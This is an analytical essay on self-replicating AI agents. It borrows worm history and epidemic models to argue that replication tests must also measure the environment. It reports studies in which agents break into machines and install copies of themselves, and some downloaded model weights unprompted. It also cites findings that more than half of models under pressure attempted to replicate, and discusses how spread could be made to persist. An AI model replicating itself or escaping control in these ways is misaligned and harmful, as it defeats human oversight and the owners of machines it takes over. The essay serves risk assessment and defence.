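# What research on computer worms implies for measuring the risk of self-replicating AI

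## Computer worms, AI agents that copy themselves, and the question of sustained spread

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. One of the first to spread widely on the internet did so in 1988, and security researchers have since studied why some worms reach hundreds of thousands of machines while others stall after a few. In 2025 and 2026, several groups showed that AI agents, which are language models equipped with tools for acting on a computer, can also copy themselves to other machines. A successful copy does not show whether the copying would continue outside the laboratory or die out.

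These terms come from the worm literature. A host is a computer on which a worm or an AI copy runs or could run. A host is susceptible if the program can reach it, break into it, and either run there or use it to support a copy running elsewhere. Removal is anything that ends a host's part in the spread, such as patching it (installing a fix for the flaw the program exploits), cleaning it, disconnecting it or switching it off.

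*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) distinguishes worms from viruses by how they spread. A worm runs independently and sends "a fully working version of itself" to other machines, whereas a virus attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program does. A worm need not be malicious, and researchers at Xerox PARC built worms to do useful work across a network, taking the name from the "tapeworm" programs in a 1975 science fiction novel by John Brunner. By Spafford's definition, an AI agent that copies itself from machine to machine is a worm, regardless of who launched it or why.

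### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto an internet of about 60,000 computers. On each machine it reached, the program collected the names of other machines, tried several ways to break into them, and repeated the process on each one it entered. According to Spafford's chronology, it ran on a computer at Cornell at about 5 p.m., had reached Stanford by 9 p.m., and by midnight had infected machines at about a dozen universities and laboratories across the United States.

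The worm could infect only Sun 3 workstations and VAX machines, and only if they ran Berkeley versions of the UNIX operating system. At the University of Pennsylvania, none of the machines it attacked was susceptible, and all 210 attempts logged there over twelve hours failed.

Elsewhere the worm limited its own spread by copying itself too much. One copy in seven skipped the check for other copies on the same machine, so copies accumulated until computers slowed to a crawl or crashed, and crashed computers could not infect others. Many sites disconnected themselves, which slowed the worm but also delayed warnings and fixes. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 a.m. on 3 November reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m.

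Programmers at Berkeley had circulated a first fix before dawn, but it closed only one of the worm's routes, and staff at Purdue University found that machines with the fix caught the worm again. Fuller patches followed over the next day and a half. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, credits the patches with stopping the outbreak and puts the worm's disappearance from most computers at 48 to 72 hours after it first appeared. Spafford estimated that it had affected less than 5% of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000. (The figure of 6,000 that people usually quote rests, according to the programmer Paul Graham, on a guess that the worm had reached a tenth of the network.)

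Monitors kept recording infection attempts until early December. The copies making those attempts could still replicate, but there were few hosts left that they could infect.

### What an AI agent consists of

A trained language model is a large file of numbers called weights. A model is open-weight if anyone can download that file. The companies behind most of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet.

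A model's weights cannot act without a harness, the software that lets the model use tools and work over many steps. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, which they call "scaffolding", in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The harness sends the model a prompt that states a goal and lists the available actions. The model writes out the action it has chosen, the harness carries it out on a computer and adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats. This takes computing power, usually from graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to hold the weights.

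Copying an agent requires putting its weights, harness and prompt together on hardware that can run them. The Morris worm entered a new machine as a 99-line program, which then fetched the rest of the worm. By contrast, one model in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has about 119 gigabytes of weights and ran on two data-centre GPUs, although the smaller models in the study needed only one.

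An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* objected that replicating a full language model is "not like copying a small worm", and considered self-replication infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This is a good objection for the largest models but a weaker one for small models. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied cheap internet-connected devices such as off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of the nine hardware types they tried. Small models still made mistakes when they had to carry out all the steps of replication in sequence. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, think small models may overcome this within months.

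A replica is a working copy of an agent. It is fertile if it can make further replicas. A copied model may answer questions perfectly well on its new machine but not be fertile, because it lacks the tools, network access or instructions to copy itself again.

### Four things called AI self-replication

An agent acts most like a classic worm when it breaks into a computer, installs its weights and harness there and starts them up. Air and colleagues demonstrated this, as did Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, with a prototype built largely at the University of Toronto. The parent does not have to send its weights to the copy, because an agent can download an open-weight model from a public repository. Some agents in Air and colleagues' experiments did so unprompted. Infected machines also do not all have to hold the model. In the Toronto design,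 a weak device extends the worm's reach and sends its queries to an infected machine that has a GPU.

An agent could also rent a machine from a cloud company and install a copy of itself on it. Renting is part of an older concept, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which Kinniment and colleagues named in 2023, when they were the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. The team later became the nonprofit METR. An agent capable of ARA can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and change strategy when one fails. An agent that spreads by renting is limited by its income and by the vigilance of the companies that rent out machines. METR later examined these limits in its analysis of "rogue replication".

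A third process spreads only text, not model weights. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 that a malicious instruction can spread between AI applications such as email assistants, because an assistant that reads the instruction repeats it in something another assistant will read. Every recipient already has a model running, so hardware doesn't limit the spread. The spread depends on how many assistants read one another's output and how often they follow the instruction.

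Finally, ordinary malware can send queries to a commercial AI service instead of carrying a model, so that only the small program replicates. If the provider notices the traffic and closes the account, every copy that relies on that account loses access to the model at once. Guan and colleagues ran an open-weight model on the machines their prototype took over, so no provider could cut off its access in this way.

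*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) analyses a different case from all four, in which people use AI to help write conventional worms. Such a worm may contain no AI. It would spread much as the destructive worms WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017, and AI's contribution would be to let more people build one.

### Capability, propensity and sustainability

Air and colleagues divide self-replication into capability (whether an agent can replicate if it tries) and propensity (whether it would try). Their experiment measured capability, since the prompt told the agent to break in and copy itself.

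The evidence on models' propensity to replicate themselves depends heavily on circumstances. Air and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who gave models control of a computing cluster and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models attempted to replicate. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations even as the capability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. When a person deliberately launches an agent with orders to spread, the agent's propensity matters only if it leads the agent to refuse.

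Sustainability is the separate question of whether the copying would continue if an agent could replicate and did. Everything that follows is about this question.

Guan and colleagues call their worm "self-sustaining", meaning that it runs on computing power stolen from its victims, so its operator pays nothing for each new infection. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* repeated the phrase without that explanation, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the worm would keep spreading. A worm that is self-sustaining in Guan and colleagues' sense can still die out if defenders clean machines faster than it infects new ones. Removal also matters for forecasts. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a replicator on cheap devices might double in number in a matter of days, but a population doubles only if new copies outnumber the copies that people remove.

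An outbreak that dies out can still do harm. Halstead and Righetti report that an accidental kill switch halted WannaCry after seven hours, yet they estimate that the worm still caused about $1 billion in damage. Sustainability affects how far a worm can spread and whether the spread ends without an extraordinary effort to stop it, but these are only part of what makes a worm dangerous.

### The argument in premises

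The case for bringing worm research into the evaluation of AI agents rests on three premises and a conclusion.

1. Spread sustains itself only if each copy makes, on average, at least one further fertile copy before its removal. This average is the reproduction number, R, and the value R = 1 is the threshold. The next section tests the premise.
2. R depends on the environment as well as on the agent. The sections on the supply of machines and on removal test this for agents that break into computers, and the section on generation time adds the speed of the response. The sections on instructions and on rented computers ask whether the premise holds for those routes too.
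3. A test that fixes the environment in the agent's favour measures only part of R. The section on how often an attempt yields a fertile copy checks this against the experiments of 2026.
4. So replication evaluations, the tests of whether or how well an agent can copy itself, must also measure the environment. The section on those evaluations works out what that would involve.

The first premise follows almost directly from arithmetic. If 100 copies produce 80 successors, and those 80 produce 64, the outbreak is shrinking even though it has produced 144 successful replications.

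The Morris worm illustrates the second. The same code that failed in 210 attempts at Pennsylvania reinfected a gateway machine at the University of Utah so often that within an hour the machine's load was at least ten times its normal level. Susceptibility is harder to measure for an AI agent. The Morris worm carried a fixed set of attacks, so anyone who knew the set could tell which machines were susceptible. The Toronto worm devises an attack for each target, and a more skilful model would be able to infect more of them. The number of susceptible hosts therefore depends partly on the agent, so a measurement made for one model can't be reused for every later one.

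Air and colleagues themselves provide much of the support for the third premise. They gave the agent its target's address, planted a single easy flaw there, left out the defensive layers of a real company's network, and made sure a suitable GPU was present. They write that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have GPUs and are also reachable and exploitable, but they did not test this. Test conditions can also work against the agent. Air and colleagues did no fine-tuning for the task, and Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would have helped their worm hide. A laboratory success rate may therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the real world, and it is impossible to tell which from the laboratory rate alone.

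Capability tests alone were enough to assess weak agents. If an agent fails to copy itself even when the target is known, undefended and properly equipped, its R in a harsher setting is likely to be close to zero, and evaluators don't need to count susceptible servers to reach that conclusion. Kinniment and colleagues used this kind of evidence to judge the agents of 2023 "far from capable of ARA", though they warned that the same tests could not rule out the capability in the near future. Agents now sometimes pass such tests, but a pass under easy conditions is compatible with an R of 0.01 or an R of 10, depending largely on quantities that the tests held fixed.

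## The reproduction number and the threshold for self-sustaining spread

### Spread without removal

The simplest model of a worm leaves removal out. A vulnerable host is either susceptible or infected, and an infected host stays infected for good. Epidemiologists call this the SI model, after the initials of the two states. Suppose an infected host would produce b new infections a day if every other vulnerable host were still susceptible. When a fraction i of the vulnerable hosts already have the worm, that fraction of its hits goes to waste, and it produces only b × (1 − i). The infected fraction then grows at the rate

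di/dt = b × i × (1 − i)

The solution is an S-shaped logistic curve. Growth is nearly exponential while i is small, fastest when half the hosts are infected, and slow once few uninfected hosts remain.

For a worm that picks addresses at random, *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) gives b as r × V/N, where r is the number of addresses an infected host tries per unit of time, V the number of vulnerable hosts and N the number of possible addresses. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) uses a rate of six addresses a second for Code Red, a worm of July 2001, and counts about 360,000 vulnerable web servers among 2³² (about 4.3 billion) addresses. On those figures, each infected server passed the worm to about 1.8 others an hour at the start.

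The SI model has no threshold. However small b is, the infected share eventually reaches 100%, and a smaller b just delays it. Slowing a worm therefore helps only if people use the extra time to remove it.

### Adding removal

Two standard models add removal. In the SIR model, a host goes from susceptible to infected to removed, and a removed host can't catch the worm again. (The R in SIR stands for "removed"; elsewhere in this section, R is the reproduction number.) In the SIS model, a host that loses its infection becomes susceptible again. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008) compares SIR to mumps and SIS to flu. A properly patched computer follows the SIR pattern, but one that its owner cleans or restarts without closing the security hole follows the SIS pattern, like the Purdue machines that caught the Morris worm again after a partial fix.

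Suppose an infection lasts D days on average, so that a fraction 1/D of the infected hosts drop out each day. Early in an outbreak, when nearly every vulnerable host is still susceptible, the number of infected hosts, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = b × I − I/D = (b × D − 1) × I/D

An infected host that produces b new infections a day for D days produces b × D in all, which is the reproduction number. The outbreak grows if this number is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less. Both models have the same threshold because they differ only in what happens to a host after removal, and early in an outbreak too few hosts have been removed for that to matter.

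The two models differ later in an outbreak. In the SIS model, an outbreak above the threshold settles at the level where new infections balance removals. A fraction 1 − 1/R of the vulnerable hosts is then infected at any time, which is half of them at R = 2 and a sixth at R = 1.2. In the SIR model, the outbreak ends by itself after infecting a fraction z of the vulnerable hosts, where z = 1 − e^(−Rz). This fraction is 80% at R = 2 but 31% at R = 1.2, so an outbreak only just above the threshold never infects most of the vulnerable hosts.

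### The four factors of R

The daily number of new infections, b, is itself a product. An agent makes c attempts a day, a share s of its targets are susceptible, and an attempt on a susceptible host yields a fertile replica with probability q. So

R = c × s × q × D

Infertile replicas don't count towards q.

Suppose an agent attacks five machines a day (c = 5). One target in fifty is susceptible (s = 0.02), one attempt in five on a susceptible machine succeeds (q = 0.2), and a replica runs for 30 days before someone removes it (D = 30). In that time it makes 150 attempts. On average, three of these reach susceptible machines and 0.6 produce a fertile replica, so R is 0.6 and the outbreak fades. If defenders take 60 days to remove it instead of 30, R is 1.2, which is above the threshold.

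Doubling q would have had the same effect as doubling D. If a laboratory test raised the measured q from 0.2 to 1 and the other factors stayed the same, R would rise from 0.6 to 3. But if susceptible machines were also ten times rarer than assumed, R would be only 0.3.

Multiplying the four averages gives the right R only if the factors vary independently. Suppose half the replicas land on neglected machines, where they last 50 days and make eight attempts a day, and the other half last 10 days and make two attempts a day. The averages are still c = 5 attempts a day and D = 30 days, but the average number of attempts per replica is 210 rather than 150, so R is 0.84 rather than 0.6. Lifetime and attempt rate could plausibly rise together like this, because a replica on an unwatched machine has both more time and more freedom, and an estimate from separate averages would then be too low.

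Crawley and Tanaka (2026) derive the same kind of threshold from population ecology in *Ecology of AI Agents*. They model a population of working AI systems, each of which can help add more. In each interval, every system makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability q. A successful attempt adds κ new systems on average. The population also loses a fraction μ of its members in each interval. It grows if κ × q exceeds μ, or equivalently if R = κ × q/μ exceeds 1. As long as the systems work independently, this threshold does not depend on the size of the population.

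### The chance of dying out early

These equations track averages, which are a poor guide when only a few hosts are infected. A worm with an R of 1.2 can still die out if defenders find the first copy before it infects another host. Researchers calculate the chance of this by treating early spread as a branching process, in which each infected host independently infects a random number of others.

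Assume that removal is equally likely at every moment of an infected host's life, so that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution. The next thing to happen to a host is then either its removal or a new infection that it causes, and new infections are R times as frequent as removals. The next event is a removal with probability 1/(1 + R) and an infection with probability R/(1 + R). Let x be the chance that the outbreak from one host eventually dies out. If the removal comes first, it has died out. If an infection comes first, there are two infected hosts, and the lines from both must die out, which happens with probability x². Therefore

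x = 1/(1 + R) + x² × R/(1 + R)

The probability of extinction is the smaller of this equation's two solutions, x = 1 and x = 1/R. An outbreak from a single host is therefore certain to die out when R is 1 or less, and dies out with probability 1/R when R is greater than 1. At R = 1.2, that probability is 83%.

*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of malicious instructions that spread between AI agents, states that any reproduction number (R) above 1 "guarantees a self-sustaining exponential outbreak". That is wrong for an outbreak that starts from one agent, which can die out by chance. The error hardly matters at the paper's estimates of R, 21 to 32, because the chance of dying out, 1/R, is then between 3% and 5%. It matters more in another case the paper considers, where operators clean half of all infected agents in every cycle. The paper's formulas then put R between about 1.6 and 2.4, and an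 outbreak from one agent would die out roughly half the time.

An outbreak is less likely to die out when it starts from more hosts, because the chain of infections from every host has to end. With an R of 1.2, an outbreak from ten separate hosts dies out 16% of the time, and one from 25 hosts only 1%. A person who wants an agent to spread can lower the chance of extinction by launching it repeatedly.

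A failed outbreak is also weak evidence that R is below 1. At R = 1.2, outbreaks that die out infect six hosts on average, including the first. Someone who watched an agent infect six machines and disappear could not tell whether R was below 1 or the outbreak had died out by chance with R above 1.

Below the threshold, every outbreak ends, but its average size depends heavily on how close R is to 1. One host produces R successors on average, those produce R², and so on, so the average outbreak totals 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) hosts. An R of 0.6 gives an average outbreak of 2.5 hosts, 0.9 gives 10, and 0.99 gives 100.

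### Uneven spread

The number of others each infected host infects can vary much more than exponential lifetimes imply. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) points out that an average R can hide large differences between individuals, as in the SARS outbreak, where a few patients infected unusually many people. In the computer worm models of *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010), half of infected hosts infect no others, and over 98% infect at most five. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a simulation of AI assistants that pick up malicious instructions from shared files, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions.

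For a given R, an outbreak is more likely to die out when the number of new infections varies more from host to host. If a few hosts cause most of the new infections, most hosts must cause none, and an outbreak that starts with one of those ends immediately. Epidemiologists often describe this variation with a dispersion parameter, k, which *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* explains. A low k means that a small minority of hosts causes most new infections. With a very high k, every host has the same expected number of new infections, and the actual numbers differ only by chance. As *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea by Branching Process Models* notes, exponential recovery times correspond to the geometric distribution, which is the case k = 1.

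*Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* gives an equation for any distribution of successors, and the extinction probability is its smallest solution. For this family of distributions, the equation is x = (1 + (R/k)(1 − x))^(−k). Its smallest solutions for an outbreak that starts from one host are as follows.

| R | Even spread (very high k) | Exponential lifetimes (k = 1) | Very uneven spread (k = 0.1) |
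|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69% | 83% | 97% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 89% |
| 5 | under 1% | 20% | 78% |

In the most uneven case, an agent with an R of 5 would still die out in nearly four launches out of five. But the average number of infections over all launches depends only on R, so if fewer outbreaks survive, those that do must be larger. AI replicas may well spread unevenly, because one on a powerful, well-connected server can do far more than one on a weak device, but nobody has measured k for them outside simulations.

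### The scan limit for random worms

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi modeled a worm's spread as a branching process to find how many addresses each infected host can try before the worm can sustain itself. In their model, the worm picks addresses uniformly at random. If V of the 2³² addresses belong to vulnerable hosts, each try finds one with probability p = V/2³², so a host that makes M tries before it is removed infects M × p others on average. The worm is certain to die out if and only if M × p is at most 1, which means M is at most 2³²/V. This limit is about 11,930 tries for Code Red, which had 360,000 vulnerable servers, and about 35,791 for SQL Slammer, which had about 120,000 vulnerable hosts.

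This is a case of R = c × s × q × D. The total number of tries, M, equals c × D, the share of susceptible targets, s, is V/2³², and q is 1 because every try that finds a vulnerable host succeeds. Scanning speed affects R only through the total number of tries. A worm that makes 10,000 tries in half an hour has the same R as one that takes a month to make them, although the faster worm leaves defenders much less time to respond. At six addresses a second, a Code Red server reached the threshold of R = 1 in about 33 minutes. A server that ran undisturbed for a day made over 500,000 tries, for an R of about 43 at the start of the outbreak.

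Sellke and colleagues proposed enforcing such a limit by counting the distinct addresses each computer contacts over a period of weeks and taking it offline for a check if it contacts too many. In 1,000 simulated Code Red outbreaks, each starting with ten infected hosts and a limit of 10,000 tries, R was about 0.84, so the average outbreak should reach about 60 hosts. Some outbreaks could be much larger. They calculated that 95% would stay below 150 hosts and 99% below 360. One simulated outbreak reached about 300 hosts, even though fewer than 30 were infected at any one time. The limit would have disturbed few users, since 97% of 1,645 computers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory contacted fewer than 100 distinct addresses in 30 days, and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

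An AI agent has a limit of the same kind, at 1/(s × q) attempts per replica. In the worked example the limit is 250, and the agent makes 150 attempts. This limit is much lower than Code Red's because one in fifty of the agent's targets is susceptible, compared with about one address in 12,000 for Code Red. Sellke and colleagues needed only the density of vulnerable machines on the internet to set a limit for a worm. That density isn't enough for an agent, which can raise s by choosing its targets well, even if the number of vulnerable machines stays the same. Sellke and colleagues also note that their method needs extending to worms that favour some parts of the network, and that it may work fully only if every network adopts it.

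### Spread along a network

The formula R = c × s × q × D suits a program that can try any address. But an infected email attachment travels only between people who write to each other, and a computer inside a company can often reach only some of the others. Researchers model such cases as a network whose links join hosts that can infect one another. Spread then depends on the per-link rate λ, which is the rate at which infection crosses a link divided by the rate of removal.

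In 1991 Kephart and White of IBM published a model in which every host has roughly the same number of links. R is then λ × ⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per host. As Chakrabarti and colleagues summarise the result, an infection dies out quickly when λ is below 1/⟨k⟩. A program with a λ of 0.05 needs an average of more than 20 links per host to keep spreading, so even a fairly infectious program will die out if hosts have few links. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White checked their ideas against records from a large population of PCs. They found that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, and concluded that this was partly because many were below the threshold. The viruses that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which they attributed to people exchanging software mostly within local circles.

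Later data fit this picture less well. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) examined reports of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Groups of similar viruses typically survived for 6 to 14 months, long after antivirus software against them became available, yet each infected only a tiny fraction of computers. If all hosts had similar numbers of links, a virus could persist at such a low level only if its λ happened to be just above the threshold, and it would be strange for this to be true of so many viruses.

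Their explanation was that the viruses spread on a scale-free network, where most hosts have few links and a few hubs have very many. If such a network is infinitely large, the SIS threshold is zero. Hubs catch the infection easily and pass it to many others, so it can persist at any λ above zero. The outbreak may still be very small. In their simulated networks the average host had six links, which would put Kephart and White's threshold at 1/6. At a λ of 0.05, less than a third of that, their approximate formula gives a lasting infection of only about 0.25% of hosts.

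In 2003, Wang and colleagues proposed a rule for the threshold on any fixed network, which Chakrabarti and colleagues later developed. The threshold is λ = 1/Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table of ones and zeros showing which hosts share a link. Λ is roughly the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step. If every host has six links, Λ is 6 and the rule gives Kephart and White's result. If one hub links to 400 hosts that have no other links, Λ is 20, the square root of 400, even though the average host has only about two links.

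In the hub example, the extra spread comes from neighbours reinfecting the hub. At the threshold, λ is 1/20. While infected, the hub infects about 20 of its neighbours, and each of them has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of infecting the hub again after it recovers. On average, the infection returns to the hub once, which is just enough to keep it going.

The feedback between a hub and its neighbours needs a hub that can catch the infection repeatedly. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) compared the SIS and SIR models on networks with hubs that were large but not numerous enough to make the network scale-free. As the networks grew, the SIS threshold fell towards zero, because the largest hub and its neighbours kept reinfecting one another and spreading the infection to the rest of the network. The SIR threshold stayed near 0.31 at all network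 sizes, because a hub that recovers permanently can spread the infection only once. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras also caution that contacts between people change over short periods, so the result for fixed links is of limited use for real diseases.

Which threshold to use therefore depends on how a program spreads and what happens to hosts afterwards. For a program that can reach any address, the four-factor formula is enough. Kephart and White's average works where hosts have similar numbers of links. Where links are fixed and owners clean machines without patching them, the eigenvalue is the safer guide. If owners patch machines, or if contacts keep changing, the important quantity is the spread in the number of links, and the SIS threshold for changing contacts is close to ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, the average number of links divided by the average of its square. (The SIR version subtracts ⟨k⟩ from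 the denominator.)

Real networks are finite, so each has a largest hub and its threshold can't fall to zero, though it can be very low. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) calculates that a strongly uneven network of 10,000 hosts has a threshold about a tenth of that of an even network with the same average number of links. An analyst who used only the average might therefore estimate an R of 0.2 for a program whose true R was about 2. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) also warns that unevenness still matters when the threshold is above zero, and that ignoring it can cause errors of one or more orders of magnitude.

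In the SIS model on a finite network, every outbreak eventually ends, because at some point all the infected hosts will happen to recover before they infect anyone. A self-sustaining infection is therefore one that lasts a very long time. Below the threshold, outbreaks end quickly. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley (2005) proved in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* that when λ × Λ is less than 1, the average time to extinction on a network of n hosts is at most (1 + ln n)/(1 − λ × Λ), measured in average infection lengths. For 10,000 hosts and λ × Λ = 0.5, that limit is about 20 infection lengths. Well above the threshold, extinction can take as long as the age of the universe, in Chakrabarti and colleagues' comparison. The eigenvalue rule doesn't guarantee that an infection just above the threshold will last, since Ganesh and colleagues also found that infections on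 a star-shaped network can die out quickly when λ is somewhat above 1/Λ.

### Hard cases for a single number

The reproduction number depends on both the agent and its environment, and environments are rarely uniform. For example, an organisation might have many identical, poorly defended computers, where each infected machine infects 1.5 others inside the organisation and 0.1 outside. An infected machine outside infects only 0.4 others. Most of the world's machines are outside, so the average over all machines is below 1, yet the agent can spread through the organisation by itself.

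Chakrabarti and colleagues cite earlier work by Hethcote and Yorke that handles such cases with a table of how strongly each group infects every other. The threshold depends on the table's largest eigenvalue, which is about 1.5 in this example if outside machines rarely infect the organisation in return. The eigenvalue correctly indicates that an outbreak can take off, but it doesn't measure how far the outbreak will spread. If 300 machines inside the organisation become infected, they pass 30 infections to the outside, and those lead to about 50 in total before they fade.

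The result is different if the world contains many organisations like the first. Suppose six of the 30 outward infections reach such organisations. Each of these infections has a one-in-three chance (1 − 1/1.5) of starting a large outbreak, so a large outbreak in one organisation leads to two more on average. The agent is then above the threshold at the level of organisations, although it cannot sustain itself on most machines outside them. An R measured inside one test network should therefore be reported with how often infections leave that network and where they arrive.

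R also falls during an outbreak as susceptible hosts run out. When only half of the original susceptible hosts are left, an agent with an initial R of 2 has an R of 1, and the SIR outbreak passes its peak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports this decline in simulated groups of 30 AI assistants. Assistants infected early passed the instructions to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, and this average fell below 1 as uninfected assistants became scarce. Every infected host except the first has exactly one parent, so the average number of successors over a finished outbreak is always just under 1, however fast the agent spread at first. Because that average hides the decline, the initial R is the value to compare with the threshold.

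An agent may also change as it spreads. Some variation is already part of q. The Toronto worm of Guan and colleagues devises a new attack for each target, but if later copies inherit nothing from the attempt, R stays the same. An inherited change is more serious because it can raise R from below 1 to above it. Suppose that 1% of new replicas adopt a tactic that raises R to 2 and pass it on to their successors. If the original agent has an R of 0.6, an outbreak from one copy has about a 0.7% chance of escaping extinction. At an original R of 0.9, the chance is about 3%, because the agent makes an average of nine further copies before it dies out, compared with 1.5 at an R of 0.6, and each copy is another chance to find the new tactic. It therefore matters how far R is below 1. The calculation also assumes that replicas do not communicate. If one replica could send its discovery to all the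 others, the whole population would change at once.

In Crawley and Tanaka's model of collaborating agents, all the agents work on one shared attempt to gain access to more computers, and the chance of success rises with the number of agents. R therefore depends on the size of the population, and a small group may shrink while a larger group of the same agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. In the model's main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses, so R is 0.5. Above about 463 agents, the success rate passes 20% and the population grows.

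The figure of 463 is illustrative and depends heavily on how much collaboration helps. In the model, doubling the number of agents reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4%. If collaboration helped twice as much, the critical number would drop to about 86, and if it helped half as much, it would rise to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that a successful attempt adds agents in proportion to the existing population, that computers to run them on don't become scarce, and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. The last two assumptions favour growth, and both are doubtful for a group of thousands.

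Even here, sustained spread needs an R above 1, since the population grows only when additions exceed losses. But if agents collaborate, a low R in a small test group is no evidence of a low R in a large one. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks include at most 16 agents per team.

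## The supply of machines that can be infected and can run a model

The worked example for R assumed that one target in fifty was susceptible. For an AI agent, the factor s is the share of targets that the agent can break into, multiplied by the share of those that can run or support a copy. If an agent can break into one target in ten, and one in five of those can run or support a copy, s is 0.02.

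### How few hosts a worm needs

On the evening of 19 March 2004, a worm called Witty began to spread through a flaw in firewall products from the company Internet Security Systems. The owners of the infected computers had all installed this security software. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) traced the worm from the traffic it sent across the internet. Internet Security Systems had already issued an alert and fixed versions, but the worm appeared only a day after the flaw became public, the shortest such interval then known according to *The Witty Worm was special*. Probably few owners had installed the fix by then.

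The Witty worm infected about 12,000 computers in 75 minutes, or one in every 358,000 internet addresses. By the scan limit of Sellke and colleagues, a host therefore had to try about 358,000 addresses, on average, to pass the worm on once. Shannon and Moore report that an infected host sent its packets in batches of 20,000, so it needed about 18 batches to try that many addresses. The worm also damaged the disks of the computers it ran on. A news release from the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) reports that half of the hosts were inactive 12 hours after the start because of this damage, filtering and patching. But a host that lasted 12 hours could try 358,000 addresses by sending just over eight packets a second, which at about a kilobyte per packet is only slightly more than a dial-up modem could send.

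The worm's author also launched it from about ten times as many hosts as any earlier worm, so it was unlikely to die out early. In *Witty once more*, a post on the blog of the security company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) considered 12,000 an undercount because many infected machines corrupted themselves before outsiders could notice them, and others sat behind firewalls that blocked their outgoing packets. The machines behind firewalls could still infect others inside the same company, so a count made from outside can miss part of an outbreak.

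Witty could spread through so small a population because each attempt used almost no resources. An AI agent that reasons about each machine it attacks makes far fewer attempts. If an agent tried 150 random addresses, as in the worked example, and broke into every Witty-vulnerable host it found, its R would be about 0.0004.

A sensible agent would first run an ordinary scanning program, which needs no model, and then reason only about the machines that looked promising. Screening raises s, the fraction of targets that are susceptible, without changing how many machines on the internet are susceptible. Half of the screened targets might be susceptible, for example, when only one address in a million is. Both values of s are correct, provided that c counts attacks in the first case and addresses in the second. A published value of s is therefore useful only if it comes with a definition of a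 target.

### Default passwords

Mirai, a 2016 worm, infected far more machines than Witty with a much cruder method. It logged in to internet-connected devices such as cameras and home routers by trying a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) tracked Mirai for seven months and measured a peak of 600,000 infections.

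At its peak, Mirai had infected about one internet address in 7,200, which made its hosts fifty times as common as Witty's. Computerworld puts the number of internet-of-things devices in 2017 at 8.4 billion, about 14,000 for every device in Mirai at its peak. Most of those devices were probably not reachable from the internet, and others had passwords that were not on the list Mirai tried. The total number of devices is therefore a very poor guide to the number of susceptible ones.

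Default passwords can be harder for owners to get rid of than software flaws. Witty's victims could install a new version of the flawed software. According to Computerworld, many cheap devices cannot receive patches remotely, and their owners rarely think of them as computers. Britain and some other countries now ban default passwords on new devices, but this will shrink the supply of vulnerable machines only as fast as people replace their old ones.

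Antonakakis and April also found that variants of Mirai competed with one another for vulnerable hosts. Malware of this kind often blocks the route it used to get in, so a device infected by one variant may be closed to the next. An AI agent that attacked the same devices today would have to compete for them with existing botnets, which are networks of infected machines under one operator's control. A count of infected devices therefore shows that they were once susceptible, but some of them may not be available to a new attacker.

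The attacks that made Mirai famous used hundreds of thousands of devices to flood websites with traffic, as Bursztein describes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. They needed very little from each device. A weak camera can send traffic about as well as a good one, but it cannot run a language model.

### Stolen credentials

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages that programmers download. When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched that computer for credentials. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it used the token to publish infected versions of the owner's packages, which other programmers then installed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. A second version of the worm followed in November.

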